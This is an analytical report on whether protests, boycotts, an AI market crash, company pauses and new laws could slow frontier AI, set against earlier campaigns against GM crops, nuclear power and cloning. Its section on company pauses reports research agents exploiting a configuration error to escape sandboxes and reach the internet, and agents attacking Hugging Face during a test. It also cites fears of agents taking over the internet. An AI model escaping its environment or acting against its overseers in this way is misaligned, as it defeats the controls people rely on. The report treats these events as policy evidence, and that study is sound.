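Croucher thinks a crash could help the industry, because companies would have to choose projects that pay for themselves. They might also develop models that need less computing power. These changes could make AI companies more profitable, but frontier progress could still slow. If computing power's yearly growth fell from 5x to 2.5x, algorithmic progress would have to rise from 3x to 6x a year to compensate. Researchers would have to achieve that with fewer chips for experiments than they had expected.

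Other writers expect a crash to benefit China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that Chinese AI has more varied funding, including from the state, and concentrates on cheap models that are easy to adopt. If American companies retreated to expensive products and government contracts, Chinese ones could win customers across much of the world. The argument rests partly on the claim that proprietary AI wasn't yet financially sustainable. That claim looks weaker now that Anthropic has reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026.

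Winning customers wouldn't necessarily put Chinese developers at the frontier. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. Chinese developers might therefore keep working at their usual pace while American ones slowed down. The crash would then delay frontier development by no more than the time by which Chinese developers trail the leaders, but they wouldn't necessarily speed up.

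Chatham House also expects American developers to seek more military work. Present contracts are far too small to replace private investment. OpenAI's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon equals about 0.2 per cent of its yearly costs. The US government spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence and could pay much more for AI if it saw the technology as vital to national security. After a crash, frontier development could then depend on a political decision about whether to rescue it.

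### How far activism caused the fall

AFP quotes an analyst at Interactive Brokers who thought the midterms "really turned the tide", because so many places had voted to restrict data centres. Democrats also won both houses of Congress after promising tougher regulation of AI. But NHPR lists higher interest rates, worries about debt and the turmoil at Nvidia as causes too.

Judging by the dates, the elections seem to have worsened a fall that had already begun. AI debt issuance had dropped by 80 per cent by September, and the Nasdaq 100 lost $1 trillion on 30 October. The $2.5 trillion loss on 5 November best fits a political explanation. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in the week to 20 November, after Huang's resignation. Even if the elections caused all of the 5 November loss, they would account for only about a third of the three losses combined. That share could be too low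 if investors sold in October because they expected the result, or much too high if interest rates mattered more on 5 November.

Opponents of AI can claim credit for only part of the elections' effect, because people voted for Democrats for many other reasons. Suppose their campaigns against data centres raised the chance of a two-year freeze in capital spending by five percentage points. If a freeze delays frontier development by one to five months, the campaigns' expected effect is a delay of about two to eight days. That is longer than the delays estimated for protests and boycotts, but the five points are a guess, and companies had not frozen their spending by December.

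A crash could also make it harder to pass a law pausing AI development. Leicht worries that lawmakers would take the crash as proof that warnings about rapid progress were hype, and would stop listening to the people who made them. He expects populist measures against AI companies to become more attractive at the same time. Campaigners might then find it easier to block a data centre but harder to persuade a government that superintelligence is close enough to need a treaty.

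## When public opposition slowed earlier technologies

European campaigners kept new genetically modified crops off the market for more than five years, and few European farmers grow any today. The German government closed every nuclear reactor in the country, as opponents of nuclear power had wanted. Both campaigns started small and faced rich companies, so people who want to slow AI often point to them. To compare them with frontier AI development, we need to know whether each technology advanced more slowly overall or just moved elsewhere.

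### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to help the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. Activists began questioning their safety in the 1980s, but most Europeans had never heard of GM crops, and European governments hardly regulated them before 1990.

Opposition to GM food in Europe grew after several news events in 1996 and 1997. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. GM crops began arriving in Europe the same year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food, but press coverage of GM food increased and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose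 from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

The campaigners against GM crops had allies among farmers, consumer groups and churches, and Green parties sat in several national governments. In 1997 some countries began banning GM crops that the EU had already approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its products in March 1998, and under pressure from Friends of the Earth, other large chains had done the same by spring 1999. Shoppers gave up very little, because GM food was only slightly cheaper and otherwise no better. The supermarkets' decisions strengthened a political shift that had already begun.

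Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, explains how a few governments could then stop approvals across the EU. A company applied to one member state, whose regulators assessed the product. If another state objected, the application went to a committee of all the member states and sometimes on to their ministers. Even after the EU approved the product, the first state still had to give written consent. The procedure as a whole had no deadline, so governments could keep asking for more information or withhold consent at the end.

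The EU approved its last GM product under the old system in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, but a World Trade Organization panel found that one existed in practice, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. FoodNavigator's *WTO rules against EU in pivotal GM case* (2006) reports that approvals resumed in May 2004, five years and seven months after the last one. The EU approved only seven products over the next two years or so.

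Research in Europe declined as well. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted the notices that companies and universities had to file before planting a trial, and found that they fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001, to 61. A news report reposted by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* puts the figure for 2002 at about 33, compared with 900 to 1,100 a year in the United States. American trials did not fall in the same way, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because American researchers had to file every year, while a European notice covered 2.6 years on average.

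Two-thirds of large agricultural companies cancelled at least one GM research project. In a survey reported in CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, about 22 per cent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. Activists also destroyed trial crops, and protecting one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. According to a European Commission report covered in GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), fear of such attacks still discouraged planting after new rules had reduced the legal uncertainty.

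All About Feed's *European GM crop area diminishes* (2012) reports that applications for field trials of GM crops in Europe peaked at 254 in 1998. There were just over 100 in 2009, and the number declined after that. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant-science headquarters to North Carolina, a decision that GMWatch attributes to protests.

Farmers outside Europe kept planting GM crops. Ichim reports in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* that the world's GM crop area grew 113-fold between 1996 and 2018. By then American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares, compared with about 0.1 million in the EU, where only two countries grew any. The campaign kept GM crops out of nearly all European fields, but the EU still imported large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

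Europe's moratorium may have slowed some research in other countries. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a study of 558 attempts to improve the quality of food and other plant products, for example by making them more nutritious. Innovation levelled off around 1998 and then declined. The researchers link this mainly to Europe's halt and its influence on regulators elsewhere. An industry group paid for part of the study. Lheureux and Menrad's data suggest another cause. European trials of such crops were already declining from 1995, and the same decline occurred in the United States, where developers faced high costs and technical problems.

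There is no clear sign of a worldwide delay in genetically modified crops that resist insects or weedkillers, by far the most widely planted kinds. American companies led their development and could sell to farmers in North and South America, so restrictions in Europe did little to hold them back.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Four things hurt the American nuclear industry at about the same time. Electricity demand slowed, construction costs rose, opposition became better organised, and two accidents frightened the public. The accidents were a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986.

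The accidents cannot have started the decline. American power companies placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew by only about 3 per cent afterwards, so companies no longer needed many of the plants they had planned.

Demand also helps explain why few new countries adopted nuclear power. The IIIEE, an environmental research institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. From the 1960s to the 1980s, rich or large countries with fast-growing electricity demand generally connected one unless they had very large fossil fuel reserves. By the 1990s, few such markets were left. This does not explain why countries that already had reactors stopped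 building them.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, try to isolate the political effect of Chernobyl. After the accident, yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country in 15 democracies. In 19 other countries, it stayed about the same or fell by 0.3. Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil-fuel interests in democracies used public fear to weaken a competitor. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel donations were no less likely to support nuclear power. Afterwards, those who received more were more likely to vote against it, especially on close bills.

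The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the voting data. Democracies had been adding reactors faster, so their growth could fall further. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive regardless of the accident. And reactors that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered in the 1970s. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, partly answers this last objection by attributing the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays, which could affect plants already on order.

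Opposition may itself have caused some of the rise in costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger pro-environmental politics, but coal plants, which many environmentalists of the time preferred, did not. Expensive labour or high interest rates alone should have raised the cost of coal plants in those states too. The author calls this suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs.

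Costs can also stop a reactor when protesters play little part. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned two unfinished reactors because of delays and overspending. Construction of two similar reactors in Georgia continued with federal support after their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

Weak demand therefore best explains why orders stopped in the 1970s, while opposition and the accidents probably made it harder for the industry to recover. The studies do not support a reliable estimate of how much each factor contributed. If opposition worked largely by raising costs, the earlier estimates for data centres may be too low, because they count cancelled projects but not the extra cost of those that go ahead.

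### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany closed nuclear reactors that were already running at a profit, so cost overruns and weak demand cannot explain the closures. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the plant was never built. The Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and entered the national government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Their coalition passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

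Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors in 2010, which was worth around €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Huge protests followed in Germany, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. She suspended the extension, and parliament then voted for a new phase-out. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

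Fukushima determined when Germany decided to close its reactors, but the accident alone does not explain the decision, since France and Britain kept theirs. Germany had a party that could win votes by closing reactors. The policy after Fukushima also changed less than it seemed to, because under the earlier law the last reactors would have closed around 2022 anyway. In 2011, the protests mainly reversed a recent concession to the industry.

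Power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning more fossil fuel. Makarin and colleagues cite a study that puts the social cost of the closures after Fukushima at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution. Meanwhile, much of the world's reactor construction had moved to Asia. In 2019, companies were building 51 reactors worldwide, only three of them in western and central Europe and two in the United States.

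### Human cloning and the Luddites

No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, almost 30 years after the announcement of Dolly the sheep. Scientists, churches and governments condemned human cloning within weeks. A European treaty banning it opened for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has no federal ban, so professional disapproval has probably mattered there as well as law.

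This restraint was easier to maintain than a pause in AI would be, because cloning is dangerous and offers most people nothing they want. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The norm stopped one use of the technology, but scientists continued to improve the underlying technique. They produced human stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018.

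The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, are the best-known example of failed opposition. Most of them objected to low wages and poor-quality goods more than to the machines themselves. In the first year they destroyed about 1,000 knitting frames, perhaps 4 per cent of those in the Midlands. Some employers raised wages for a time, but the government sent around 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

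Owners could replace broken machines or move. After attackers destroyed 55 of his lace machines in 1816, John Heathcoat moved his business from Loughborough to Devon. Luddites in the north-west had attacked power looms, but the number in Britain still rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833.

| Case | Input attacked | Main allies | Trigger | Delay | Where the work went |
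|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Legal permission, customers | Green parties, farmers, supermarkets | Mad cow disease, first imports, Dolly | Over five years without approvals; planting still rare | Mostly to the Americas |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Legal permission, money | Environmental groups, fossil-fuel companies | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Decades with few new reactors, only partly because of opposition | New construction mostly in Asia |
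| Nuclear power in Germany | Legal permission | Greens, Social Democrats | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Permanent so far | Fossil fuels replaced much of the output |
| Human cloning | Legal permission, skilled people | Scientists, churches, governments | Dolly | Almost 30 years, with little demand | Into animal and stem-cell research |
| Textile machinery | Machines | Local communities | Low wages, expensive food | None nationally | Some owners moved within England |

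### Research that applies these cases to AI

In 2023, a researcher who had joined several AI protests wrote two pieces about what such cases mean for AI. In the first, the researcher examined whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development, and concluded that they could, but probably not soon. The evidence came from 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. Small protests had worked against GM crops, and the researcher found no late-1990s demonstration against the crops that drew tens of thousands of people. The main obstacle to an AI pause was that no party in power supported one. The researcher also argued that the event that triggers opposition need not be a disaster, since the cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody, and that campaigners should talk about injustice more than about the probability of extinction.

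Parts of that analysis are now out of date. The researcher thought AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry, which spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By 2026 QuitGPT's organisers were accusing OpenAI alone of spending $50 million against state regulation. Campaigners have also gained allies in Congress and among state governors, and that year's break-ins by AI agents could be a trigger. The researcher had expected companies facing strict rules in California to move to Texas, which has since paused new grid connections for data centres.

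The second piece examines whether societies have ever refused a technology. The researcher wrote it partly in reply to Suleyman, who had compared AI with electricity and other technologies that spread throughout the economy. The researcher thinks AI is better compared with technologies that involved similar companies, governments and fears. For each case, the piece estimates how many percentage points protest added to the chance of a restriction.

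| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a test of equipment for dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

These figures are informed guesses, because the researcher spent only two to four hours on most cases. If the GM estimate is right, protest caused an expected delay of 20 to 34 months in European approvals. That is far longer than the nine hours estimated earlier for a year of AI protests. However, the GM figure covers a campaign of several years and a halt in one region rather than the whole world.

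One critic of the second piece objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments saw as uniquely important for competitiveness. The researcher replied that German reactor owners had €73 billion at stake, and that some Swedish politicians thought nuclear weapons were vital to national security. The Swedish case shows that a country can give up a strategic technology, but Sweden relied on its own judgement about its security, whereas an AI pause would need rival governments to trust each other.

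### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has more committed customers than GM crops had. ChatGPT's users get something they want, while European shoppers could barely tell GM food from any other. A ban on training new models would let people keep the current ones, so they would notice it less than losing a service they already use. Armed forces and businesses waiting for better models would notice the effects sooner.

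AI also develops much faster. Europe approved its last GM crop 31 months after the mad cow announcement, which was quick for a political campaign. In that time, AI developers would multiply their effective compute about a thousandfold at the 15-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, or about 180-fold at a slower 7.5-fold yearly growth. A campaign as fast as the one against GM crops could therefore succeed only after several more generations of models.

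In other ways, AI is easier to restrict. Seeds are cheap to copy and farmers can plant them almost anywhere, but frontier developers depend on advanced chips that come mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The researcher thinks control over this hardware could let the United States impose a temporary pause on its own. Protesters lack that control, so they would first have to persuade the government.

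Like nuclear plants, data centres are large, visible and slow to build, which gives opponents time to organise. But developers can move a data centre used for training more easily than a power station, because it can be hundreds of miles from anyone who uses the model, while a power station has to be connected to its customers.

### Successful campaigns are easier to remember

People usually choose these examples because the campaigns ended in a restriction. The second piece openly looked for cases of restraint in which protest may have mattered. Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971, but the piece left this case out, partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest.

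Suppose campaigners had tried to stop 70 technologies and succeeded with seven. A study of only those seven might find that every campaign had political allies and a shocking event that triggered it, but it wouldn't show how many of the 63 failed campaigns had them too. It would also lead readers to overestimate a new campaign's chance of success, which would be one in ten if it resembled the group as a whole. A fairer study would list every technology that faced organised opposition in a particular decade and then follow what happened to each.

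One reader of the research pointed out that some successes may also be forgotten. If opponents stop a technology early, people later assume it was never going to work, and a short campaign leaves fewer records than one that fails for 20 years. So the list of famous cases may omit both quick victories and ordinary defeats. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the famous cases are better evidence of how opposition can work than of how often it succeeds.

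## How small acts could add up to norms, laws and pauses

When British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients one after another, each chain that changed probably made the decision look safer to the next. Defenders of small acts hope for a similar sequence in AI. They think one signature or resignation makes other people more willing to act, and that enough people acting will change company policy, law or relations between governments. They don't claim that one such act slows a training run.

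### One changed threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how such a sequence can work. In his threshold model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a collective action before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of nine waits for nine others to act.

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company are deciding whether to sign a letter asking for slower development. Each has a threshold, the number of names they need to see on the letter before they sign, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first engineer signs, which is enough for the second, whose signature is enough for the third, and eventually all ten sign. But if the second engineer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, and the other nine engineers' thresholds stayed the same, only the first would sign, because everyone else would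 be waiting for at least two names.

An outsider seeing only the two letters would probably think that one company had many worried engineers and the other had one eccentric. A small turnout is therefore weak evidence of how many people are close to joining. The first engineer to sign can't tell either, so she doesn't know whether nine others will follow, as in one company, or none, as in the other.

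Companies can have thresholds too. If each of five leading developers will pause only after the other four have, all five can honestly support a pause and none will begin one. Hassabis's support for a pause in principle comes close to this, as does an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, calls that "a pledge that never has to be kept". A developer that stops first will lead to further pauses only if some rival needs just one example. A law avoids the problem within one country because it binds every developer there, whatever their thresholds.

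### When most acts do nothing

The value of a signature on such a letter, like that of a resident's objection to a data centre, is the size of the result multiplied by the chance that the signature is decisive. Suppose executives will delay the next training run by six weeks once enough employees have signed a letter, and the employees know only that the required number is between 1 and 1,000. Each signature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the delay. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so a signature is worth about an hour of delay on average, even though 999 of the 1,000 trigger nothing. By comparison, if a million cancelled subscriptions set OpenAI back nine hours, one cancellation is worth about three hundredths of a second.

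This reasoning works only if people can reach the threshold. If executives would give in only to 5,000 signatures and the company has 3,000 employees, each signature is worth nothing. An employee who sees a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is reachable should value her signature at six minutes instead of an hour. Defenders of collective action therefore have to show who could grant their demands and how many people it would take to persuade those decision-makers.

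Reachable thresholds are more plausible for skilled staff than for the general public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using this in recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

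He is a chief executive praising his own strategy, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. That would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. A rival also gives up much less by copying a safety test than by delaying a model, so winning a delay might take far more than a few candidates.

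### Open letters and their effects

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, used a public letter to ask all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No leading developer paused, and training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a pause would have delayed development without making it much safer.

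The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. The statement was aimed at governments, so its effect should appear in bills. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, which has much the same central demand. But two months earlier, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The bill's sponsors could have been responding to the statement, the attack or both.

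The evidence that the July 2026 letter from AI company employees had influence goes beyond timing. The letter's website is called Pacing the Frontier. Two months later Amodei, the head of a leading developer, used the same phrase for the goal of his plan and in the title of his piece, and linked to the site. The employees had supplied at least the wording of his request for a slowdown.

Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

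Amodei's plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so even his full plan is more modest than the 2023 letter's proposal.

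Rivals answered within days. Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

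Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Hassabis also backed Amodei, but that Trump refused and said "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Some critics of the industry objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that AI companies should police themselves, least of all one that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

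By late November OpenAI was proposing a limit based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, while a perfect predictor would score 1 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure progress. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers this to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same chips more efficiently.

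Published scores could lower companies' thresholds, since each company could more easily see whether its rivals were keeping to the limit. OpenAI released years of its own figures. Suleyman supported the idea, and Microsoft published a score for one of its models. But the limit can't delay a model until someone sets it, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't define the safety milestone or specify who would verify it.

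### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

| Company | What it stopped or held back | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | Part of the training, and internal use, of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour |
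| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date | It needs to get better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | To give researchers time to study it |

Holding back a release costs a company money and keeps a capability from the public, but the company's researchers can keep using the model. Only OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's postponed pre-training directly interrupted the training of frontier models.

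OpenAI paused training after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then set teams of agents to look for other ways out, and they found several. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

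Anthropic says that no incident caused its training delay. Amodei described the delay as a precaution that the company will extend if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), smaller research projects continued, dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others would follow.

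Outsiders can't check the delay because, as the blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. The blog's author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training by "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

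A six-week postponement may delay capability by less than six weeks. If chips and algorithms keep improving at the 15-fold yearly rate assumed earlier, Anthropic could begin in January with about 37 per cent more effective compute than it had in November. The model would arrive later but be better, and Anthropic could catch up to where it would have been without the postponement. The delay would last only if moving staff to safety work left a gap in other research, or if the company kept postponing.

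### Whether public pressure helped

OpenAI's security failure is enough to explain its September pause, but pressure may have affected how the company responded. The pause began about eight days after Amodei's essay, and Altman had just said that pacing was a major subject of discussion at OpenAI. A company whose staff and main rival are already talking about slowing down has less to lose by stopping for 11 days than one acting alone. There is no record of how OpenAI made the decision, so this is a guess.

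Anthropic's case is less clear because the company names no incident. It disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, before the midterm elections, so the election results can't have caused the delay. Coxon's resignation, the employees' letter and the September protest all came earlier and might have contributed. But the theft of its next model would hurt Anthropic's business, so it had a reason to improve its security even if nobody had complained.

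Protesters marched past both Google's and OpenAI's offices, yet Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI and Anthropic, which interrupted training, had both admitted to break-ins by their own agents. Incidents therefore seem to predict pauses better than protests do, although three companies are far too few to be sure.

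If pressure from staff and the public raised the chance of Anthropic's six-week delay by ten percentage points, the expected effect would be a delay of about four days. That is more than a boycott could plausibly achieve, but the ten-point figure is a guess, with no better support than the others like it.

The table compares the pauses with the earlier estimates.

| Cause | Delay | Who is delayed |
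|---|---|---|
| A year of protests that adds 0.1 points to the chance of a one-year international halt | 9 hours (expected) | All developers |
| A million cancelled subscriptions, with nobody switching to a rival | 9 hours | OpenAI |
| Extra filtering because of poisoned data | 1.4 days | Developers that need the extra filtering |
| All sites that block crawlers disappear, and developers replace most of the text | 2 days | Developers that obey the blocks |
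| Data centres cancelled from January to September 2026 | 2.5 days (range 9 hours to 34 days) | Mostly American developers |
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's postponed pre-training | Up to six weeks, or more if extended | Anthropic |
| Two-year freeze in capital spending | 1 to 5 months | Most developers |

A decision inside one company can thus delay that company for longer than most outside resistance could, but it delays the frontier much less. OpenAI's pause ended a month before Anthropic's began, so at least one of the two was always free to train. Google was also releasing new models, so the two pauses together may have barely delayed the best available AI.

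### Safety rules and limits on training

A law could make all American developers stop at once. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to restrict AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone a recess until members had passed safeguards. Democrats will have majorities in both houses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

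Many of the planned bills would make AI safer without necessarily slowing it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the main ones. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, assess risks and accept independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Developers could meet all of these requirements while training their next models.

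Other bills would restrict development itself. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a new safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to bar models that can build better versions of themselves, known as recursive self-improvement, until other protections are in place. The FRONTIER Act has elements of both approaches. It would let the commerce secretary suspend development that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", though this power would delay nothing until a secretary used it.

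Amodei's November proposal is also a mixture. He wants regulators to be able to block training when a model passes a set capability level without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to a cap on computing power, but that he doesn't specify any levels. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial version of this.

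Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 per cent faster, a 90-day wait sets research back by about eight days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by a little over one. The wait would matter much more if a model could build its successor without human help. If that took a week, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle from 7 days to 97.

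AI doesn't yet work that quickly or independently. According to Tech Trenches' summary of a METR report, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers.

Companies may ask for less in private than they do in public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been showing congressional staff a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The model would have had to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would change that part, and Amodei wrote in his November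 essay that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of the law without taking it seriously. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected in his response to Amodei that rules written around rich frontier companies would help them keep newcomers out, and that nobody had explained how to control the regulator.

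Trump is a larger obstacle for supporters of a pause. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as "100% in favor" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. On 9 November the Senate exceeded that share when it advanced a bill on building permits and electricity costs by 73 votes to 25, but neither that vote nor the ballot measures on data centres show similar support for a limit on training. In an exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This gives Republican lawmakers some reason to cooperate, though voters who worry about electricity bills may not want a pause in research.

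### If only one company or country slows down

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waits and Google doesn't, Google gains customers and perhaps influence over the technology. Altman and Brockman ask for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also argue that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A company that expects to fall behind has a reason to end its pause early, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain.

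The same objection applies to countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He has an interest in the answer, but Epoch AI's measurements roughly agree. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

If Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, an American pause can delay the world's frontier by no more than America's lead over China. A one-year American pause would therefore delay it by about seven months. A campaign that raised the chance of such a pause by one percentage point would delay it by about two days in expectation.

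Chinese developers might slow down if American developers paused. Some train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and they would have no newer models to copy. Once they caught up with the American frontier, they would have to find the next advance themselves. On the question of whether China would then push the frontier much further, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. But Chinese companies could also gain customers and hire frustrated researchers.

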